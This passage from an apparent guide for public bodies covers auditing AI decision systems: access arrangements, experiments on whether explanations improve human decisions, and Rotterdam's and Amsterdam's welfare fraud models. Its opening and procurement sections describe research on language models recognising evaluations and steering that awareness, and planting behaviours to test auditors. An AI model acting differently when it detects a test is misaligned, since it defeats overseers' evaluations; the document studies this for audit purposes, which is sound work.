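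Behavioural tests alone could not have produced this estimate, which makes it one of the better arguments for white-box access. But the directions may contain more than awareness of tests, and weakening them could also have made the model less cautious in general. As a control, the researchers used directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Their effects were either smaller or indistinguishable from chance, so not just any change to the activations would have the same effect. A loss of caution could still explain the result, so a direction for general caution would have been a more informative control.

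An office can reduce the problem without looking inside a new system. It can test the system on real cases by having it draft replies to current letters, which are not sent. This would not cover rare emergencies such as the one at the credit union, so staff would still have to write realistic letters to test those.

### What a public body can obtain

A public body can seldom choose freely between these kinds of access. What it can get depends on how it acquires the system:

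| Arrangement | What an evaluator can do | What she usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The office uses a model through a vendor's interface | Send inputs, change them and compare the outputs | The model's internals, its training data and the separate filters around it |
| The office runs an openly released model itself | All of the above, and read or change activations, retrain the model and keep one version fixed | The training data, unless the developer has published them |
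| The contract gives an independent evaluator access | Whatever the contract lists | Whatever it leaves out |

A vendor's interface is enough to measure errors, compare groups and run edits like the one that explained Gemma's mistake, but it may not support the black-box tools that did best in *AuditBench*. Those tools need control over the raw text that goes into the model, so that the investigator can remove the usual chat format or write the start of a reply. An ordinary chat service may not allow this, and the investigator that had only ordinary chat succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Before buying, an office should ask which of these functions the interface offers, and whether the office's evaluator may use them even if caseworkers may not.

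Developers can also allow some white-box work through an interface, without releasing the model. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI let customers retrain GPT-3.5 through an interface that never gave them its parameters. They also describe giving auditors full access to a mock model and mock data, on which they write tests for the developer to run on the real system. They acknowledge that designing interfaces that are both flexible and secure is still an open problem. Some requests could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters, so they suggest a procedure for settling disputes over what auditors may request.

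An office doesn't need the developer's permission to look inside an openly released model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six such models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama3.3-Nemotron-49B. The study compared activations from real conversations and tests, calculated a direction for evaluation awareness, and strengthened or weakened it to see what changed. An office would need specialist staff or a contractor to repeat this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made the work easier by publishing ready-trained natural language autoencoders for several open models. The office must also check that an open model does the job well enough. It can test this on its own letters before deciding how much the extra access is worth.

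A contract can go further than either arrangement by covering documents as well as the model. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it, since an audit may reveal weak performance or poor management and expose them to legal claims. A public buyer has the most influence before it signs. Suppliers will object that an auditor could leak the model, but other industries deal with similar risks. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites in person. An AI supplier could likewise have the evaluator work in a secure room on its premises, so the parameters never leave the building.

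The trials suggest that such a clause should give the evaluator past decisions with their outcomes, the right to run altered inputs in large numbers, and, if the system is a language model, control over the raw text. It should also give her a description of the training data and the results of the supplier's own tests, which the supplier can provide with little effort and which may point directly to a fault. Access to internals is worth demanding for questions that queries can't answer well, such as whether the model recognised the supplier's safety tests. The office can also test the evaluator by having a third party plant a behaviour in an open model and seeing whether she finds it. Her report should state what access she had and which methods she used, because a finding of no faults means little if the reader doesn't know where she could look.

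## Experiments with people: do explanations lead to better decisions?

Suppliers often promise that showing an explanation beside an AI system's advice will help a caseworker who decides claims notice when the advice is wrong. Whether it does is a separate question from whether the explanation is faithful, because she may ignore a faithful explanation, and an unfaithful one may still make her look at the file again. To test the promise, researchers give people the same cases and the same advice, show an explanation to only some of them, and compare their decisions.

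### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is correct.

Suppose officials decide 100 yes-or-no cases, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. Without explanations, they follow 80 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90 per cent of right advice and 75 per cent of wrong advice:

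| Who decides | Correct decisions if the advice is right in 80 cases | Correct decisions if the advice is right in 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Officials without explanations | 74 | 68 |
| Officials with explanations | 77 | 64 |
| Nobody, the office always follows the advice | 80 | 60 |

In both columns, explanations make officials worse at telling right advice from wrong, but they still raise officials' accuracy with the better model. At these rates, explanations raise accuracy whenever the advice is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. In a study that uses a very accurate model, explanations can therefore improve participants' decisions even though participants would have done better still by always following the advice.

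Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges a different weakness. Its participants received only correct advice, so the study could not detect over-reliance, and anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

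### Explanations next to a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. People who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, which was either a highlighting of influential words or phrases in the review or a short written argument for the logic question. Each group had about 100 people.

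The AI's advice improved people's accuracy even without explanations. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, more often than the AI alone. When highlights chosen by LIME were added, accuracy was 88 per cent, not significantly different from 89 per cent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

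These averages combine effects in opposite directions. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone could correctly judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong, and the researchers suspect that participants who saw obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

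The law questions show why a good argument can do harm. For each wrong option, one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument in the same style as the explanation of the correct one. A participant who received a wrong recommendation therefore read a competent argument for it, and she had to solve most of the problem herself to refute that argument. Language models make such arguments easy to produce, as Claude showed when it defended options it did not prefer.

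Bansal and colleagues also tried showing participants the reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### A flat with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people avoid this problem when they can see a model's actual weights. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two-fact and eight-fact models gave the same rounded prices for nearly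 every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who could see this were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who were given an opaque model that used eight facts, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate.

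The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. Judging by the test statistics, the gap was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the estimates varied between people. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation.

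In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned there would be a model, and the gap disappeared. This suggests that forming a view first helped them notice the odd apartment, but the design also differed from the earlier ones in other ways. The fourth experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who saw a warning about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the gap returned, and people who could see the weights corrected the model less. With it, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. They think the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

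This is consistent with the pneumonia study, where doctors found the asthma rule by reading a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their strange apartment after reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Readable weights helped people looking for faults in the model but hindered people judging one apartment at a time. An office could follow the researchers' suggestion and show caseworkers the weights only on request, while its internal auditors study them in full. The experiments did not test that arrangement.

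The participants were members of the public making one kind of prediction. A professional who uses the same model for years might learn to read it while still paying attention to each case.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was asked to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

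Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The advice changed their accuracy as follows:

| Advice | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | up 2.9 | up 0.5 to up 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | up 4.4 | up 2.0 to up 6.9 |
| Biased model | down 11.3 | down 15.5 to down 7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | down 9.1 | down 13.2 to down 4.9 |

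The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. If these averages held in a hospital, advice without explanations would lower overall accuracy once about a fifth of patients received biased predictions. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased model, but the interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore gives no good evidence that explanations helped against bias, but it doesn't rule out that they recovered more than half of the loss.

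The explanations were heatmaps of the X-rays. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and whose heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density. To spot the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was guessing pneumonia from age. A sentence stating that the score was high because the patient was 84 would have been easier to reject.

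In another medical experiment, summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the gain from adding the prediction was statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the three conditions came one after another.

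### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

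People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended strongly on which of them was more accurate. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

One group of experiments in the analysis used the same design and the same AI accuracy on different tasks:

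| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the numbers, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

Providing the AI's explanation made no significant difference, and neither did providing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might put less effort into both. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because explanations can have no effect on average and still help in some conditions and harm in others, as Bansal and colleagues found. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect varies with conditions in this way, but they had too few studies to detect it.

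Few of those experiments used the chatbots that offices now buy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

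This time, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. Taken by itself, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002), but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. An explanation that only persuaded people to follow the AI blindly would also produce this result, because the AI alone was significantly better than people alone on decision tasks. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agreed with 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions it rechecked.

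People and AI together did better when each handled a separate part of the task, although this finding is also exploratory. In most experiments in the 2024 analysis, the AI instead recommended a complete decision and a person accepted or rejected it. A benefits office could divide the work by having software compare declared income with tax records and having an official judge whether the claimant has a good reason for a mismatch.

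### When an explanation helps

These results make sense if an explanation helps only when it makes a wrong answer easier to find. Suppose a system advises refusing a claim because the claimant has savings of £18,000. An official can open the bank statement, see £1,800 and correct the error in less than a minute. If the system instead writes three paragraphs on why her circumstances suggest undeclared work, checking the argument may take as long as deciding the claim from scratch. An office that designs its own explanations should therefore make each one cite a document and a figure.

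An official can also catch errors when she has information the model lacks. She may have heard by phone that the claimant was in hospital when the form was due. An explanation that mentions the late form lets her see where that information matters, which a bare score doesn't. The bird photographs and the book reviews fit this account, since people were good at recognising the AI's mistakes where they could judge the cases well themselves. Where an official judges cases less accurately than the model, as with the fake hotel reviews, her corrections are more likely to make decisions worse.

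Having a caseworker record her own view before she sees the advice may protect her from being led by it. The third apartment experiment supports this, but only through a comparison with earlier experiments, and it tested people who had not yet seen the model. In a pilot where people estimated each price just before seeing the model's prediction, those shown the simple model's weights soon began to give first estimates close to its predictions. A caseworker who has used a scoring system for a month may do the same, and her first view would then no longer be independent.

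A warning about unusual cases has better experimental support. In the apartment study, the researchers knew which cases to mark, but an office would need a program to find them. That program could look for combinations of facts that don't appear in the training records. In the invented benefits office, it would have marked the 250 innocent late filers after the deadline moved, because the old files contained nobody like them. It would not have caught the pneumonia model's error about asthma, because the training records contained many asthmatic patients.

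### Trust is a poor measure

People can rate an explanation as useful even when it does not improve their decisions. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 57 per cent of people who saw only the AI's confidence on beer reviews rated its assistance as useful. That rose to 70 per cent among people who saw phrases a researcher had chosen by hand, with a counter-argument when the AI was unsure, but this group was not significantly more accurate than the first.

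People may also say they trust one model more than another without following it more closely. In the first apartment experiment, participants rated their confidence a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the readable two-fact model than for the opaque eight-fact one, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 118 people rated counterfactual explanations higher than LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, and such ratings cannot show whether a doctor would reject a wrong diagnosis. An office that chooses a tool by surveying its staff may therefore buy the most persuasive one.

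Trust can even harm the person the decision is about, since a claimant who receives a clear and friendly explanation of a wrong refusal may decide not to appeal. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, adds that explaining one refusal may reveal nothing about biased data or a private supplier's influence on the system. An office could check whether its letters serve claimants by measuring how often people with and without good grounds appeal.

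### The cost in time and attention

Explanations take time to read. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues spent about 17 seconds on each review, so an explanation that took ten seconds to read would have lengthened the task by more than half. In an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, one extra minute per file adds about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time official. If officials must first form their own view and this takes ten minutes, the office needs about ten more people, which may cancel the savings that led it to buy the system. The office could limit this requirement to refusals and accusations of fraud, where a wrong decision does the most harm.

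Lost attention is harder to plan for, but the apartment experiments did measure it. People who could see all eight weights made less accurate estimates for ordinary apartments than the other groups that had a model. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both of the first two experiments. Showing a caseworker twenty SHAP values for every claim could have the same effect.

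### From vignettes to daily casework

Public servants differ from the participants in most of these studies, and they may hold prejudices about the people an algorithm advises them on. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. An official might accept high fraud scores for claimants with foreign names but question the same scores for others. Wrongful accusations could then shift from one group to the other without changing the official's average accuracy, so a trial that reports only that average would not reveal the shift.

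A trial can look for this by varying the patient in the case. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American doctors each watched a video of a patient with chest pain, randomly assigned to be either a white man or a Black woman. They proposed a plan and then used an AI system that recommended what to do. The random assignment makes it possible to compare how doctors treated the two patients. But every doctor received the advice, so a change of plan afterwards could be partly due to having a second chance to think.

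Vignettes also leave out much of the job. The people judging reviews learned after every answer whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for beating the AI. An official who refuses a claim may never learn that she was wrong, and one who overrules a fraud score may have to defend her choice to a manager. The clinicians could not examine their patients again or call a colleague. Online participants finished in about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone who sees correct advice for months stops checking it or learns where the system fails.

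Some offices never start using an AI system's advice. Rajiv (2023), in *Elucidating a ‘black-box’ transcends explaining the algorithm*, interviewed 16 managers, data scientists and specialist staff at two Dutch national agencies and observed their work on three occasions. Many AI systems there were technically finished but never came into wider use, for organisational and human reasons as well as technical ones. The three groups also needed different kinds of explanation. Sixteen interviews can't show how often finished systems fail to reach wider use, but a vignette study would have missed the problem because its participants are given the advice from the start.

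An office could run its own experiment by showing explanations to a random half of its caseworkers, but the main difficulty is the number of cases it would need. To measure a difference in over-reliance to within about five percentage points, it needs roughly 770 pieces of wrong advice in each half. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, that means about 7,700 claims in each half, all settled independently by inspectors. Jabbour and colleagues got many errors to study by taking half of the AI predictions from a biased model, but this may have made clinicians more suspicious than they would be on a ward. An office can similarly mix closed files that contain known errors with ordinary ones before it lets the system advise on live claims.

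## Records from public systems in use

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and each year the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some had to send in bank statements, and others were visited by officials who reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to lower benefits or a demand for repayment.

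Records of years of real cases can fill gaps left by short experiments, but few governments release them. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, says it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities its journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. Over about two years, the city released the code, the list of inputs, its own evaluations and finally the trained model.

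Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The web page with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, which the city later said should not have happened. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities disclose less.

### Changing one trait at a time in Rotterdam

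The model combined 315 inputs through 500 boosted decision trees, each of which sorted people by up to nine yes-or-no questions. A tree could sort men by their finances and women by whether they had children. Gender therefore had no single weight that anyone could look up, since being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

Lighthouse Reports ran the model on altered records. The journalists made two copies of the training data, with everyone male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They counted how many people in each copy passed the threshold that marked the top 10 per cent of the original records. Some inputs depend on each other (a parent must have at least one child, for example), so they had to be changed together. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies. They also repeated the tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

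When everyone had poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people passed the threshold as when everyone had good Dutch. The number was a quarter higher when everyone was female than when everyone was male. Young people also scored higher.

Comparing the actual groups sometimes gave different results from changing one characteristic at a time. Parents were just over twice as likely as other people to pass the threshold. But when the journalists changed every record to show a parent of one child, the number above the threshold was only 9 per cent higher than in the original records, so much of the difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. For gender, comparing the actual groups understated the effect. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02.

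Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how such effects add up for one person. On a list of 30,000 people ranked from lowest to highest risk, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam is number 16,815, and anyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. Changing his gender to female moves him up 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959, which takes him to 28,717. These figures are approximate because the journalists did not have everyone's scores and simulated the list from an average and a spread that the city had given them. The number of places each change adds also depends on the order of the changes, as it does in SHAP.

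Black-box access would have been enough for these tests, although Lighthouse Reports presents the investigation as taking the model apart from the inside instead of analysing its outputs. The documents and training data revealed faults of another kind. The software turned any comment in the field for caseworkers' general observations into a 1 and a blank into a 0. A note that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a note that they showed none, and the manual did not warn caseworkers of this. Half the people in the data had a native-language code of 0, and the city did not know what that meant.

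The training data also contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the scores more than any other input. Queries could show that young people scored higher, but not how few of them were in the training data.

The journalists still could not tell whether the model was wrong about the groups it scored highly, because the city refused to say which people in the training data had broken the rules. They could not check, for example, whether women with high scores had broken them as often as men with the same scores. Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Random checks had found violations, including honest mistakes, in about 21 per cent of cases. If that is the right comparison, 100 investigations chosen by the model would find about 32 violations, and the other 68 would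 find none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the model really found 50 per cent more violations, but 11 more per 100 investigations is a small gain for a system that collects so much information about people's lives.

### Why Rotterdam stopped

According to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city's own tests had shown, before the journalists' investigation, that some groups were over-represented among the highest scores. The city removed some of the inputs responsible but kept using the system. In 2021, Rotterdam's court of audit warned that the input for low literacy could lead to indirect discrimination. According to a report republished by the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, the city paused the model that year after outside auditors found that some of its data could bias the results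 and that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them.

Sources give different dates for when the city stopped using the system, from mid-2021 to early 2022, but all are before the investigation was published in March 2023. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished *MIT Technology Review* story, therefore wrongly states that the investigation eventually forced the city to suspend the system. Auditors had already given the city reasons to stop before the journalists showed the public how the model worked.

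A Dutch advisory commission later reviewed each of the model's inputs. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the commission's view that cities may use algorithms to select welfare recipients for review under strict conditions. The commission would allow age and missed appointments as inputs, but not gender, number of children or a caseworker's view of someone's professional appearance. It also considered Rotterdam's method too complex for the city to explain its selections, as required. A readable model, such as the one Amsterdam had already built, would remove that objection.

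### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out the new welfare applications that deserved investigation, a selection that was the caseworkers' job. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since applicants who are overpaid have to return the money. The city also wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding something.

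Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind used in the pneumonia study, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model had 15 inputs and sent any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The inputs included the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Staff could see how many points each fact added to a score.

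Staff could not tell from this whether the model treated foreign applicants fairly. Nationality could affect a score only through inputs related to it, perhaps including the number of addresses. To judge the result, they had to know how those inputs differed between nationalities and which applications deserved investigation. The city therefore ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

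Whether the first model was biased depended on which share the city compared:

| Share | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

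The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others were worth investigating. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias on one of these measures is mathematically certain to increase it on another. That is too strong, because a perfect model would make no wrongful flags in either group and would also shrink the gap in the first row from 18 points to 13. The trade-off becomes hard to avoid when the city can't make the model more accurate and can only change who its mistakes affect.

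To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of each training case. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened the link between suspicion and facts that were common among non-Western applicants, without adding nationality to the model. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at nearly the same rate, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. According to the Pulitzer Center, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

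### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. In the earlier tests, men and non-Dutch applicants had fared worse.

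The extra flags probably came from a threshold that suited the training data but was too low for everyday applications. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants in ordinary practice. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The reweighting may have gone too far, the applicants may have changed, or officials may have judged cases differently, since the city admitted that deciding which applications were worth investigating involved subjective judgement.

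Chance could also explain the difference between women and men. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A 22 per cent higher rate among women would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance produces a gap of that size fairly often. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the numbers would be about 195 women and 160 men, and chance would be a weaker explanation. Smaller groups are even harder to check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that a model corrected for nationality might still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in particular postcodes.

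The project page on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may differ partly because there was no clear comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time.

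Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate, which fits both accounts. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine it. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. By then, the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

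Outcome tests were still necessary even though the model was readable. Counts of wrongful flags showed the bias in the first model, the apparent success of the correction and the possible new bias in the pilot. Reading the model could then have helped staff find the cause. In an additive model, the gap between two groups' average totals is the sum of the gaps in their average points for each input, so staff can see which inputs contribute most. But they must first know which group each applicant belongs to.

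Offices often lack data on the groups that the law protects. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) audit the Dutch student-finance agency with an unsupervised tool, which looks for possible bias without that data. If such a tool finds a group that the system treats differently, someone still has to work out who its members are and whether the difference is justified.

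Amsterdam had the data and let Lighthouse Reports audit the results without giving it private records. The journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic splits, before and after reweighting. Unlike Rotterdam, it supplied counts of right and wrong flags. But the journalists had to trust those counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier division of the data or its published bias figures. Offices planning to allow such audits should save each version of the model and the data used to test it.

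Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a system it could not defend, and returned to screening by caseworkers. This did not make screening fair, because the city had found in its own analysis that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had measured the caseworkers' bias in this way before the project.

### Workers who overrode a faulty score

In both Dutch cities, an official still decided what happened after a flag. Records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer evidence on whether such officials can recognise a bad score. When someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline, a program uses county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family.

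A technical fault temporarily gave the program wrong values for some of its inputs, so workers saw incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores, and the ones the program should have produced, with the workers' decisions. Workers changed their decisions after the program arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

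This result is more encouraging than that of the hospital experiment, in which a biased model misled clinicians with or without explanations. One likely reason is that hotline workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history themselves. However, the study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one that correct inputs would have produced. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about the child, and this comparison can't show whether workers would notice.

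Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human–AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed workers and watched them use the tool. The workers knew little about how it calculated the score and formed their own theories. They wanted to know more about which facts it used. They also saw that the score estimated the risk that the county would remove a child from home within two years, while a worker taking a call has to judge whether the child is safe now. Some felt pressure from the organisation about how they used the score.

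The county could answer most of these questions with a list of inputs and a plain statement of what the score predicts, without a readable model or an explanation tool.

### What public registers disclose

The Dutch government runs a public Algorithm Register, where government bodies describe the systems they use. Residents can use it to learn that a system exists, what data it uses and what officials do with its results. Readers can compare the register's entries for Rotterdam's model and Smart Check with what journalists and auditors found.

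Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* says that the Rotterdam model is out of use and that the city dropped a successor because it could not rule out bias. According to the register's English translation, the model did not process age or health status. But Lighthouse Reports, which had the model itself, found that age was its most important input, and the advisory commission's list of inputs included ADHD and visits to a psychologist.

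According to the entry, the chance of bias was limited because the model only determined whom the city invited for an interview. This confuses bias with the seriousness of its consequences. If the model wrongly selects more women than men, the selection is biased even if an official later clears them all, and the women have still been investigated. The entry's field for an impact assessment, an advance study of a system's risks, is empty.

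Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is fuller and names three assessments. The city edited it in September 2025, nearly two years after ending the project, but left in the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and assesses applications better than staff do. The entry marks the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results, so readers cannot tell from it why the city abandoned the model.

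The two entries also list ten systems as similar, three of which have an empty impact-assessment field. Two of those three are in use and classified as impactful: one checks the assets of people who receive income support, and the other picks out addresses where several unrelated people live. Algorithm Register shows the same gap for a system that Amsterdam uses to compare faces when people register with the city. When the field is empty, residents can't find an assessment where they would look for it, though someone may have assessed the system. The ten related entries are not a random sample.

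A register would be more useful if each entry gave the date and results of the latest test on real cases, including error rates by group, and kept those results after the system was no longer in use. Claimants would still need the office to tell them whether the system had flagged them. In Rotterdam, auditors found that claimants had no way to know this.

### Which people and which systems leave records

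Officials usually learn whether someone broke the rules only if they investigate, so how they choose cases can distort both the model and later judgements about it. Suppose 21 per cent of both men and women on welfare have made a reportable mistake. The city investigates 100 men at random and finds 21 mistakes. It investigates 100 women after tips from neighbours, which are right half the time, and finds 50. A model trained on these 200 cases would rate women as more than twice as likely as men to make mistakes, although the true rates are equal. Testing it on more cases selected in the same way would not reveal the error.

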